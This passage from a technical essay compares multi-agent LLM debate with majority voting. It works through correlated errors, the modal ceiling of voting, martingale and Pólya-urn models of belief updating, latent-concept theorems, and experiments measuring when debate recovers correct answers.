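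Another of Ji's tests supports that caution. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents could read the full previous round and 78.8% when they could not. Arguments that mostly repeat what is already there can apparently still improve verdicts. However, the test used only one dataset and compared two versions of debate, not debate against voting.

A debate still wastes its extra calls when later messages add nothing useful. How often that happens depends on the models and the questions, and cannot be worked out from the bounds.

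### Independent errors and shared errors

The bound for votes assumes that ballots are independent once the question and the correct answer are known. If they were, a vote's accuracy would not level off early. In the earlier example, where one sample is right 70% of the time, a vote of nine would be right about 90% of the time and a vote of 25 about 98%, with accuracy rising towards 100% as more ballots were added. More generally, an ideal reader with enough independent samples can identify the correct answer, as long as a different correct answer would change how often the model gives each reply.

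Yang and colleagues instead observed that groups with one model and one prompt stopped improving at about four agents, and that votes of sixteen scored only about 65%. They attribute this to redundancy. Under their own assumption, however, redundancy makes another vote useless only when the earlier votes have almost settled the answer, so a plateau at 65% is evidence against that assumption.

Shared errors explain the plateau better. The table compares three models that each get 70% of two-option questions right when they answer once. Two come from the earlier examples, one with independent errors (top row) and one with a favourite answer to each question (middle row). The third has fully shared errors (bottom row).

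| How the errors fall | 1 ballot | 3 ballots | 9 ballots | Very many ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on every question | 70.0% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time on three quarters of questions, 10% on the rest | 70.0% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 75% |
| Always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% |

Only the model in the top row satisfies the independence assumption. In the bottom row, every vote repeats the first, so eight more calls add no information.

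Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain where such patterns come from. Condorcet's theorem assumes that jurors vote independently given the truth. But misleading evidence misleads all the jurors together, so their votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth. They prove that as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The proof assumes that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would.

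For same-model agents, the question and the weights take the place of the evidence in court. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this by having a small Llama model answer 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce, with a correlation of 0.0007, so repeated answers to one problem are almost independent of each other. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of about 0.40.

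Bay and Yearick found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 for two larger Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. The correlation in the middle row of the table, 0.57, is within this range.

Different models can share errors too. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines stock-trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right only 59.9% of the time. The correlation between errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent voters.

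Correlation alone does not create a ceiling. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as votes are added, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the shared factors push accuracy below one half. If they never push it that low, the vote still converges on the truth, but more slowly. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on some questions and 55% on the others has correlated errors, yet a large enough vote would get all of them right.

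A defender of the bound could drop the independence assumption and explain the observed plateau by shared errors, but the sum of single-call figures would then no longer be a proven limit. This explanation also covers only repeated answers to the same prompt, whereas debaters receive a new prompt after every exchange.

### When the question already fixes the answer

On mathematics problems, as with the gems question, H(Y|X) is zero, so the bound reduces to 0 ≤ 0 for both voting and debate. This lack of usable evidence does not rule out higher accuracy, since a vote over 40 solutions raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 18 points. Voting helps there because a real model falls short of the ideal reader, and debate could help for the same reason if it uses extra computation well.

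The natural fix is to measure the uncertainty of an observer who cannot work out the answer. Someone who knows only that a question has four equally likely options starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and every informative message reduces it. This makes the bound meaningful but still loose, because a complete and convincing solution would supply all 2 bits, which again allows either method to reach perfect accuracy.

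Whether the independence assumption holds also depends on this choice of observer. For an observer who knows the model's weights and the full question, the ballots are independent because they differ only through random sampling, but they carry no evidence, so the bound is trivial. For an observer who does not know the weights, the ballots do carry evidence, but they share any mistakes the weights produce. The assumption therefore generally fails when the bound is not trivial. The exception is a model that is equally accurate on every question, like the one in the top row of the table.

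The limit set by the weights, I(θ;Y|X), is more robust because it doesn't need the independence assumption. But it is the same for votes and debates, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### What a count of answers throws away

A vote has a more practical limit, which comes from how it reads the ballots. It keeps the number of times each answer appears and discards the reasoning. With enough samples, it returns the model's most frequent answer, right or wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a short proof with a rate. If a question has m possible answers and the most frequent one leads the runner-up by a margin γ in probability, a vote of K samples returns it with probability at least

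1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer 25%, and two other wrong answers 15% each. The margin between the top two answers is 0.2, so the formula guarantees that a vote of 205 samples returns the most common wrong answer at least 95% of the time, while a single sample is correct 25% of the time.

The accuracy of a large vote on a test is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. On the 500 competition problems, the small Llama model was right on about 27% of single attempts. Voting over about 64 samples raised accuracy to 45%, and further samples changed little. At least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems. For a larger Llama model on GSM8K, with up to 10,000 samples per problem, voting levelled off at 87%, although a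 correct answer appeared at least once for every problem.

The gap between these figures overstates what a better method could achieve, because a model that tries hundreds of answers will get some right by luck. The gap is also smaller in some settings. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that voting chose a more common wrong answer over a correct one on 6.6% of problems.

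Bay and Yearick also found that the small Llama model was right on more than half of its attempts for only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong, where its wrong answers were so scattered that the correct answer was still the most common. Voting is therefore stronger than the two-option examples suggest, and any rival method has to preserve those correct answers.

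A method can also improve accuracy without debate, using the same samples. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from a small Qwen model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group kept more weight on its own choice when its eight answers agreed, and gave the rest of its weight to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions, this method scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the 16 groups.

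The entire gain came from the weight that groups kept for themselves, so comparing reasoning did not add to it. The rival vote had also reduced each group to a single ballot and counted ties as errors, so part of the gain may have come from restoring information that this two-stage vote had discarded. A simple count does not make the best use of a set of ballots, but methods other than debate can also improve on it.

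Shin's bound gives the most direct information-theoretic argument against debate, but it does not show that voting wins, because here too a count retains less information than the ballots contain. Where the bound applies, the latest round of a debate carries no more information about the original evidence than the opening round, which consists of the same independent answers that a vote would use. So the bound, unlike the shared ceiling, compares the end of a debate directly with a set of ballots.

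If two agents start with the same wrong answer and a visible arithmetic error, while a third gives the correct solution, a vote returns the wrong answer. If the agents then read the three solutions, notice the error and change their answers, the debate reaches the correct answer without adding any information to the opening round. Shin does not deny that debate can improve accuracy, but the paper focuses mainly on whether the reasoning stays tied to evidence. In one debate set-up, the agents kept 88% of the baseline accuracy, while a score for how well the evidence supported their claims fell by 43%.

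### New prompts for the same weights

The modal ceiling depends on both the model and the prompt, so changing the prompt can change it. A voter is given only the question, but a debater is also given the transcript, which may change the model's most frequent answer. The bounds don't determine whether that change makes the most frequent answer correct more often.

Some evidence suggests that repeated sampling leaves knowledge in the weights unused. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They drew 1,000 answers per question and trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a proposed answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the classifier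 ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it.

No vote over those samples could have selected these answers. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to taking the model's most probable answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40% improvement was impossible because the models never produced the correct answers.

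This supports the idea that the ceiling set by the weights can lie above the limit of voting, but it doesn't show that debate can close the gap. The classifier had access to internal activity that debaters cannot read, and was trained on questions with known answers. It was also given the correct answer as a candidate, whereas debaters would have to produce it themselves. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so rewording might have been enough to elicit some of the missing answers. A user can reword a question and take a vote without any debate.

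Reading other agents' responses can also make a wrong answer harder to correct. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares debating agents with the same agents working alone over several turns. When the initial majority was wrong, debates among copies of a Qwen model ended in unanimous support for that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without communication. For a Llama model, the figures were 76% and 43%. On questions that began with a two-to-one split, the agents settled on the initial majority answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Although the transcript had changed the prompt, debate usually produced the same answer as a vote at the start.

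## Why does one model of belief updating predict no average gain from debate?

Debate improves an agent's answers only if reading other answers moves the agent towards the truth more than away from it. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent keeps a tally of answers and adds every answer it reads. Movements towards and away from the truth then cancel on average, however long the debate lasts.

### A tally that grows with every answer

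The tally is a mathematical description of an agent's behaviour, and a language model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. For a question with K possible answers, the tally is K positive numbers, called pseudo-counts because they work like counts of past observations. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. If there are two possible answers, with a count of 3 for the correct one and 2 for the wrong one, the agent's belief in the correct answer is 3/5, or 0.6.

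To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such sets. Its average matches the shares in the tally, and its spread narrows as the total grows. The agent then draws an answer using those probabilities. Overall, it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share, so this agent is right 60% of the time. An agent with counts of 30 and 20 is equally accurate, but new answers change its belief much less.

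In each round, the agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. Suppose two agents both start with counts (3, 2). Both answer correctly with probability 0.36, which raises the belief to 5/7. Exactly one is right with probability 0.48, which lowers it to 4/7, and both are wrong with probability 0.16, which lowers it to 3/7. Weighted by probability, these results average 0.6, the same as before. This can also be calculated directly: the agents give 1.2 correct answers on average, so the expected belief is (3 + 1.2)/7 = 0.6.

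A quantity that changes at random is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. Choi and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. For the proof, let a be the count for the correct answer, S the total, p = a/S the belief, and n the number of answers read. The expected number of correct answers among them is np, so

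expected next belief = (a + np)/(S + n) = (Sp + np)/(S + n) = p

Two copies of a model start with the same counts and read the same answers, so their counts stay identical and the condition holds in every round. After ten rounds, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, and so is the final vote between the two. A vote among four independent answers is right 64.8% of the time.

### Pólya's urn

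Choi and colleagues relate their result to Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory. An urn holds three red balls and two blue ones. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw, but the expected share of red balls, calculated before the first draw, stays at 60%.

In the debate version, red stands for the correct answer. Each agent draws a ball and returns it before anyone adds the new ones, so a round with two agents adds two balls. Early draws matter most because the share of red changes less and less as the urn fills.

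In the classic urn, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. If the urn starts with three red and two blue balls, the final share averages 60% over many urns, but a single urn has a 5/16 chance (about 31%) of settling below one half. Similarly, agents in a debate that follows the same logic can settle firmly on a wrong answer even though they initially leaned towards the right one.

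### How voting magnifies a small lead

Choi and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns a vote among N agents that have not read each other's answers. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of its closest rival. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is correct with probability at least

1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

As N grows, this approaches 1, provided that the correct answer is the most likely one.

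With two possible answers and a 60–40 split, Δ is 0.2 and the theorem requires more than 50 agents. For 200 agents, it guarantees at least 63% accuracy, though the actual accuracy is above 99%. Choi and colleagues also prove a sharper version for agents that are right more than half the time. It guarantees at least 98% accuracy for 200 agents. For five agents it guarantees only 9.5%, though their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time.

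The main experiments used five agents. With four possible answers, five agents meet the condition of Theorem 1 only if the correct answer leads its closest rival by more than 89 percentage points. The theorem explains why voting works in large groups, but it guarantees almost nothing for groups of the size that usually debate.

### The same accuracy, but a weaker vote

Choi and colleagues conclude that "majority vote does essentially all the work". Theorem 2 alone does not establish this, because a revision debate also ends in a vote, which could magnify a lead as much as a vote at the start. The conclusion also depends on the fact that agents who read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes afterwards.

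For example, when three agents each have counts (3, 2), their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time before they read anything. The table shows the possible outcomes after one exchange.

| Correct answers in the opening round | Probability | Each agent's belief after reading them | Accuracy of a new vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
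| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |

Averaged over the four cases, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the new vote is right only 64.2% of the time because a good opening round helps the vote less than a bad one hurts it. The loss is small because the agents' starting counts are fairly high compared with three new answers. If each agent started with counts of 0.6 and 0.4, the new vote would be right about 62.6% of the time. If the agents ended in complete agreement, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. The debate also took six calls, and a vote among six independent answers is right 68.3% of the time.

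Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the effect of shared errors as a smaller number of voters. If ρ is the largest correlation between two agents' choices of the same answer, N agents count as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent agents. Liu and colleagues use this number to calculate an upper limit on the vote's error rate. A higher correlation raises this limit, but it does not always make the vote less accurate.

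On questions that the model usually gets wrong, correlation between the agents' answers can help. If the three agents start with counts (2, 3), their first vote is right 35.2% of the time, and their vote after one exchange is right 35.8% of the time. Voting magnifies the wrong answer's lead, and shared errors make it magnify the lead less. Under the urn model, voting therefore does better on questions where the correct answer is already ahead, and debate does slightly better on two-option questions where it is behind.

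### What the tally leaves out

The update rule does not depend on which answer is correct, so the same proof shows that the expected belief in each wrong answer also stays constant. Choi and colleagues therefore assume that the exchange is neutral when they choose the rule, and the theorem follows from that assumption.

The model also leaves out the content of arguments. In the gems example, the agent that had answered 225 accepted the other agent's calculation showing that there were 140 rubies. Under the counting rule, that message would have added one count for 595, the same as a bare guess of 595. An answer of 225 would have added one count for 225 even if its reasoning contained a visible mistake.

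Agents also treat their own answers as new evidence, even though those answers came from their existing beliefs. After one exchange, an agent's total rises from five counts to seven, so its belief becomes harder to change although it has learned nothing about the question. An agent that recognized the others as copies of itself might reasonably ignore their votes. Its accuracy would also stay the same, so neutrality does not depend on agents counting answers as new evidence.

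Two extensions show that the result depends on treating all answers equally. In Liu and colleagues' version, agents also examine what they read, and their beliefs improve on average if this private critique favours the correct answer more than their current beliefs do. In Zhu and colleagues' version, agents give more weight to confident answers, which also improves their beliefs on average if confident answers are more often right. Zhu and colleagues add that counting answers leaves out their position in the prompt, which can affect how language models respond, and any further reasoning by the agent.

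The condition on neighbours' beliefs holds for copies of one model that all read each other, but it can fail in other arrangements. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line, each starting with counts (1, 1), where only an agent at one end answers correctly. After one exchange, their beliefs in the correct answer are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief of 0.40 is above the three-agent average of 0.383, so its expected belief falls slightly in the next round. The condition also holds for an agent that reads only its own previous answer, so the belief-updating model predicts no average gain from revising alone either.

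The model also needs a fixed list of answers. Choi and colleagues suggest extending it to longer texts by grouping those with similar meanings. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks break the theorem's conditions, because responses are open-ended and agents do not update by counting answers. Debate may therefore change the average quality of the writing, for better or worse.

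### Is measured accuracy really flat?

To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents before any vote and described the results as "essentially flat". The table gives their figures for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The first column of results is from separate runs of a single agent without debate. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF tests whether it can pick the more helpful or less harmful of two replies.

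| Benchmark | One agent, no debate | Average agent, round 1 | Average agent, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal Logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Between rounds 1 and 5, accuracy changes by about one point or less on four of the seven benchmarks. It falls by between four and five points on both arithmetic and GSM8K, and by almost nine on Formal Logic. Chance could explain part of the Formal Logic drop, since that test has only 126 questions, but accuracy falls in every round. The average over all seven benchmarks drops from 66.9% to 64.4%. Agents based on a Llama model instead improve on arithmetic, from 63.4% to 69.8% between rounds 1 and 2.

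The starting point matters even more. Choi and colleagues number the independent answers as round 0, so round 1 appears to be the first exchange, and their flatness check leaves out any change this exchange causes. For Qwen, round 1 scores about 27 points lower than a single agent on arithmetic and about 10 points lower on GSM8K. Persuasion may not be the cause, since debating agents also have to handle a longer prompt, but a neutral exchange would not produce drops this large.

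Average accuracy can also stay flat when the model is wrong about individual questions. Suppose debate always strengthened the majority. A question with 70% correct answers would move towards 100%, and one with 30% would move towards zero. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy would remain 50%, although the belief would not be a martingale on either kind of question.

Choi and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on Formal Logic. For three rounds with each of the two models, they repeated the next round five times from the same set of earlier answers. Average accuracy rose from its starting value in five of the six comparisons and fell in one, by between 0.5 and 2.3 points. This supports the prediction that debate leaves average accuracy roughly unchanged, but on only one benchmark. Each agent in this test also read only some of the other agents' answers, and the theorem does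 not guarantee a martingale in that case.

In a larger experiment, debate raised the accuracy of the majority answer by 8.5 percentage points. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and then debate for three rounds. Across 6,525 debates, nearly all using copies of one of three small open models, debate corrected 804 wrong majorities and overturned 251 correct ones.

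The urn model can produce such gains, but mainly on questions where a vote does worse than a single answer, and losses on other questions would offset them. The model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The result does not show that debate beats voting with the same number of calls, because the initial vote used three calls and the full debate used twelve.

With other language models, debate comes closer to producing no average gain. In Li and colleagues' test of GLM-4.6 on 200 questions, debate corrected five wrong answers and made six right answers wrong, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%. They also compared debate with solitary revision in 12 settings, starting both from the same answers. Solitary revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties were credited at their expected value, it scored between 1.6 points lower and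 0.4 points higher. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from leaving fewer ties.

### Changing the rule in favour of correct answers

If a neutral rule gives no average gain, a rule that protects correct answers should give one. Choi and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" that has access to the correct answers. Once an agent answers correctly, the oracle keeps that answer fixed for the rest of the debate. After five rounds among Qwen agents, accuracy on Formal Logic was 68% with the oracle and 50% without it. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 83% with the oracle and 71% without it.

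No one can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. It also improves accuracy even without useful discussion. An agent that is right 60% of the time would reach 84% if it ignored everyone else and tried once more whenever it was wrong. The experiment suggests how much a perfect way of recognizing correct answers would help, but it doesn't measure what agents learn from each other.

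Choi and colleagues also tried two rules that use the previous round's majority answer in place of the correct answer. Under the "conformist" rule, an agent that agrees with the majority keeps its answer. Under the "follower" rule, each agent adopts the majority answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise generates a new one. For Qwen agents that all read each other's responses, two rounds of plain debate averaged 0.733 across the seven benchmarks, while both rules averaged 0.763.

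Neither rule matched the plain vote, which averaged 0.769. The rules did well on some benchmarks, such as CommonsenseQA, where the conformist version scored 0.860 after two rounds and the vote scored 0.830. The overall shortfall comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 0.99 and neither rule did better than 0.92. The arithmetic test has only 100 questions, and without it the best follower version would be slightly ahead of the vote. But five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds make 15 calls, while the plain vote used five.

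Both rules work by making the debate behave more like a vote. If every agent always adopted the majority answer, the debate would return the result of the opening vote.

### Settling on a shared misconception

A year before Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, described another way for debate to go wrong. In their model, an agent infers an underlying idea, or "latent concept", from what it has read and then answers on the basis of that idea. If θ stands for a possible concept, the probability of a reply is proportional to

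Σ P(reply|θ) × P(question|θ) × P(θ) × P(message 1|θ) × … × P(message n|θ)

with the sum running over all concepts. The first three factors describe how the agent would answer alone, and the rest describe the influence of the other answers.

Repetition has a stronger effect here than in the urn because the messages' likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that, after reading only the question, an agent considers the right concept four times as likely as a misconception. It then reads three messages, each twice as likely under the misconception. Together they favour the misconception by 8 to 1, so the agent now considers it twice as likely as the right concept. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, three wrong answers would lower the belief of an agent with counts (4, 1) in the right answer from 0.8 to 0.5, leaving the two answers tied.

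Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the most likely concept approaches zero. Once all the agents infer the same concept, their next messages express it and make it look even more likely. They also prove that as the number of messages pointing to the same concept grows, those messages outweigh both the other answers and the question itself. Both results are about large numbers of agents or messages, so they don't rule out two agents changing each other's minds.

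Another of their theorems applies to groups of any size. A model has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions of a certain type, a wrong concept seems to explain the question better than the right one. The more agents share this misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. Copies of one model share all their misconceptions, and Estornell and Liu expect different models with similar training data to share many of them. But the theorem compares debates with more or fewer misled agents, and a vote among misled agents would also tend to be wrong.

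Estornell and Liu tested how far agents follow a majority by showing models 11 answers and varying how many supported a randomly selected target answer. The more answers supported the target, the more likely the models were to give it themselves. Since the target was random, this suggests that the number of supporting answers influences an agent whether or not those answers are right.

The same framework can also support a more favourable view of debate. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) notes that varied answers can strengthen a correct hypothesis, while correlated ones entrench a shared error. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses latent concepts in its proof that debate can beat the initial vote. The proof relies on an assumption that *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* lists as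 an "initial correct seed".

Estornell and Liu tried to prevent premature agreement by changing what the agents read. Between rounds, their method keeps a varied selection of answers, favours those most relevant to the question, and has a model list and correct the errors in them. With six copies of GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy from 74% to 79% on high-school questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. With six copies of Mistral, arithmetic accuracy was 19% in plain debate and 18% with the changes. The corrections need extra model calls. Estornell and Liu compare their method with single models and plain debate, but not with a vote.

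## When can debate recover a correct answer that the vote missed?

A vote misses a correct answer when too few samples give it, however good their reasoning is. An agent that reads the reasoning might still pick the correct answer. Whether debate beats voting then depends on how well a model chooses between answers that have already been proposed. Comparing the two methods at three model calls each is enough to work out how well it must choose.

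### The smallest fair contest

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability p. In majority voting, three samples vote. In debate, two samples answer, and if they disagree, a third call reads both and picks one. Let q be the probability that the third call picks correctly.

The two samples are both right with probability p² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the debate is right with probability

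p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The vote is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³. Subtracting this from the debate's score gives

debate − vote = 2p(1 − p)(q − p)

Unless the model always gives the same answer, 2p(1 − p) is positive, so debate wins exactly when q exceeds p.

In a vote of three, the third ballot matters only when the first two differ, so it breaks ties, as the settling call does in a debate. The third voter does not see the arguments and is right with probability p, while the settling call takes them as input and is right with probability q.

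| Settling call is right (q) | Debate when p = 0.6 | Debate when p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 49.6% |
| 100% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| *Vote of three, for comparison* | *64.8%* | *35.2%* |

When p is 0.4, a settling call that picks at random already beats the vote, because voting increases the wrong answer's lead. Beating the vote on such questions therefore doesn't show that the call understood the arguments. When p is 0.6, the call has to be more accurate than a fresh attempt at the question to beat the vote. Even a perfect call leaves some errors, because it has nothing to settle when both samples agree on the wrong answer.

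Counting tokens makes little difference here. With the lengths used earlier, a ballot takes 400 tokens and a settling call 1,000, so the debate uses at most 1,800 tokens, enough for four ballots. Four ballots are no more accurate than three if a coin flip breaks ties, so the condition is still q > p. A fifth ballot would raise the vote's accuracy to 68.3% when p is 0.6, so q would have to exceed 67.2%.

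On a real test, p varies between questions, and samples disagree mostly on the harder ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 72.5%, but when two samples disagree, a third sample is right only 57% of the time. A settling call that is right 60% of the time on those questions would beat the vote. The fair comparison for q is therefore the accuracy of another sample on the disputed questions, which can be well below the model's accuracy on the whole test.

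### Recovered answers, new answers and damage

With more agents and more possible answers, debate can also find an answer that nobody proposed, or spoil one that the vote had right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, account for all of these effects with an exact identity. They define recoverable headroom, H, as the share of questions on which some agent gave the correct answer but the vote chose a wrong one. The gain over the vote is then

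gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

R is the share of headroom questions that debate gets right. M is the share of questions on which no agent initially proposed the correct answer, and I is the share of those that debate gets right. V is the vote's accuracy, and L is the share of its correct answers that debate turns into wrong ones. The identity holds for any debate because the proof only involves sorting the questions into these three groups and counting how many change in each.

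In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added small random noise to the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and chose four variants whose answers complemented each other. On 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU, the opening vote was right on 217. Debate recovered 16 of the 35 headroom questions. It also reached the right answer on two of the 48 questions where no agent had initially proposed it, but got six wrong that the vote had right. The final score was 229, a gain of four percentage points.

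Damage matters a great deal because the vote is usually right. For four identical copies of the Qwen model, averaged over five benchmarks, the vote's accuracy was 75.7% and headroom was 7.4% of questions. Spoiling 1% of the vote's correct answers therefore loses about as many questions as debate gains by recovering 10% of the headroom. Debate recovered about 53% of the headroom and damaged 5% of the correct answers, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points in total, helped by correct answers that no agent had given at first.

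This gain is measured against a vote on the opening answers, which uses fewer calls than the debate. To compare the two methods with the same number of calls, V has to be the accuracy of a larger vote, and a correct debate answer counts as a gain only when that larger vote is wrong.

Across 20 combinations of benchmark and agent group for the Qwen model, headroom and gain correlated at 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because Zhao and colleagues calculate both figures by subtracting the opening vote's accuracy, so an unlucky opening vote raises both. Headroom doesn't guarantee a gain. Every group of OLMo3-7B agents had 3.3 to 6.3 points of headroom on a set of mathematics problems, but debate lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

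Debate also has fewer chances to correct the vote as agents converge. Among the identical Qwen copies, headroom fell from 7.4% to 1.0% over five rounds. On net, 2.3 points of that drop came from questions where the majority became correct, and the other 4.1 points came from questions where the correct answer disappeared from the discussion.

### How much evidence does a minority need?

To describe what makes recovery possible, Zhao and colleagues extend the tally model, in which agents only count answers and gain nothing on average. They let an agent add extra counts for answers that hold up when it checks them. The agent's belief in the correct answer then rises if and only if

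(extra counts for the correct answer) / (all extra counts) > current belief in the correct answer

This condition has the same form as q > p. In both cases, the new judgment has to favour the truth more strongly than the existing answers do.

Suppose three of four agents give a wrong answer and one gives the correct one, and the reader's prior belief carries the weight of one more count, split evenly between the two answers. The tally is 3.5 to 1.5, so the belief in the correct answer is 30%. If checking adds four counts, two for each answer, that belief rises to 39%, even though the check was no better than a coin toss. The wrong answer still leads. The correct answer needs more than three of the four extra counts to overtake it, because its advantage in checked evidence has to exceed the two-count lead.

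If three agents had been right instead, the same uninformative check would have lowered the belief in the correct answer from 70% to 61%. The checking therefore has to be better when more of the opening answers are correct.

The extra counts are a bookkeeping device, and nobody can read them directly from a language model. The condition therefore specifies what debate needs but does not show that any model provides it.

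### Changing the evidence while the answers stay fixed

Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing only the messages an agent read from other agents, while keeping the question, the agent, its first response and the candidate answers the same. They used two models and two tests, MMLU-Redux and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). For each combination of model and test, they drew 50 saved debates in which the opening answers included both a correct and a wrong one.

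In one version of the experiment, the agent received three short messages supporting the correct answer and then wrote a new response. Control versions offered no evidence, withheld the supported answer, or used reasoning from an unrelated question with its answer removed.

| Model and test | No evidence | Three messages for the correct answer | Answer withheld | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
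| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 32% | 46% | 34% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | 38% | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| OLMo3-7B, GPQA | 30% | 86% | 30% | 30% |
| OLMo3-7B, MMLU-Redux | 30% | 88% | 30% | 20% |

Average accuracy rose from 32.5% without evidence to 65.5% with support for the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to truth, but an agent that simply follows its peers would also improve, because all three messages supported the correct answer.

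In another test, the researchers took correct and wrong reasoning of equal length, removed every mention of an answer, and measured how each text changed the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones. In all four combinations, this relative log-probability was 2.0 to 5.5 units higher after correct reasoning than after wrong reasoning. A difference of two units multiplies the odds by about seven. But a gullible agent that follows any argument to its conclusion would also show this gap.

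The most telling measure compares how far each text moves the agent from its starting point. If the agent were equally swayed by correct and wrong reasoning, correct reasoning would help as much as wrong reasoning hurt. Correct reasoning helped more in every combination, by 1.4 to 6.8 units, and all four confidence intervals excluded zero. This is some evidence that the agents respond to the quality of an argument. But the agents usually started out wrong, so wrong reasoning may have had less room to push them further.

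Full responses also influenced agents more than short supporting messages did, whereas a majority vote would have counted each response as one ballot. For agents that had started with a wrong answer, a correct response from the original debate had about the same effect as two short supporting messages on GPQA, and more than three on MMLU-Redux.

### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu and colleagues prove that a debate can end with higher accuracy than its opening vote. In their model, as in Estornell and Liu's, agents infer a hidden concept from what they read, and each response multiplies the odds of one concept against another. A response that fits the correct concept much better than any other concept can therefore outweigh several responses that weakly favor a wrong one.

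The proof relies on six assumptions:

- Once an agent has settled on a concept, its response doesn't depend further on the question or the discussion.
- The correct concept leads to the correct answer more often than any other concept does.
- The question itself is more likely under the correct concept than under any wrong one.
- Every concept starts with some positive probability.
- The agents' responses are independent of each other, given the concept.
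- At least one opening response fits the correct concept better than any other. This is the "seed" of the debate.

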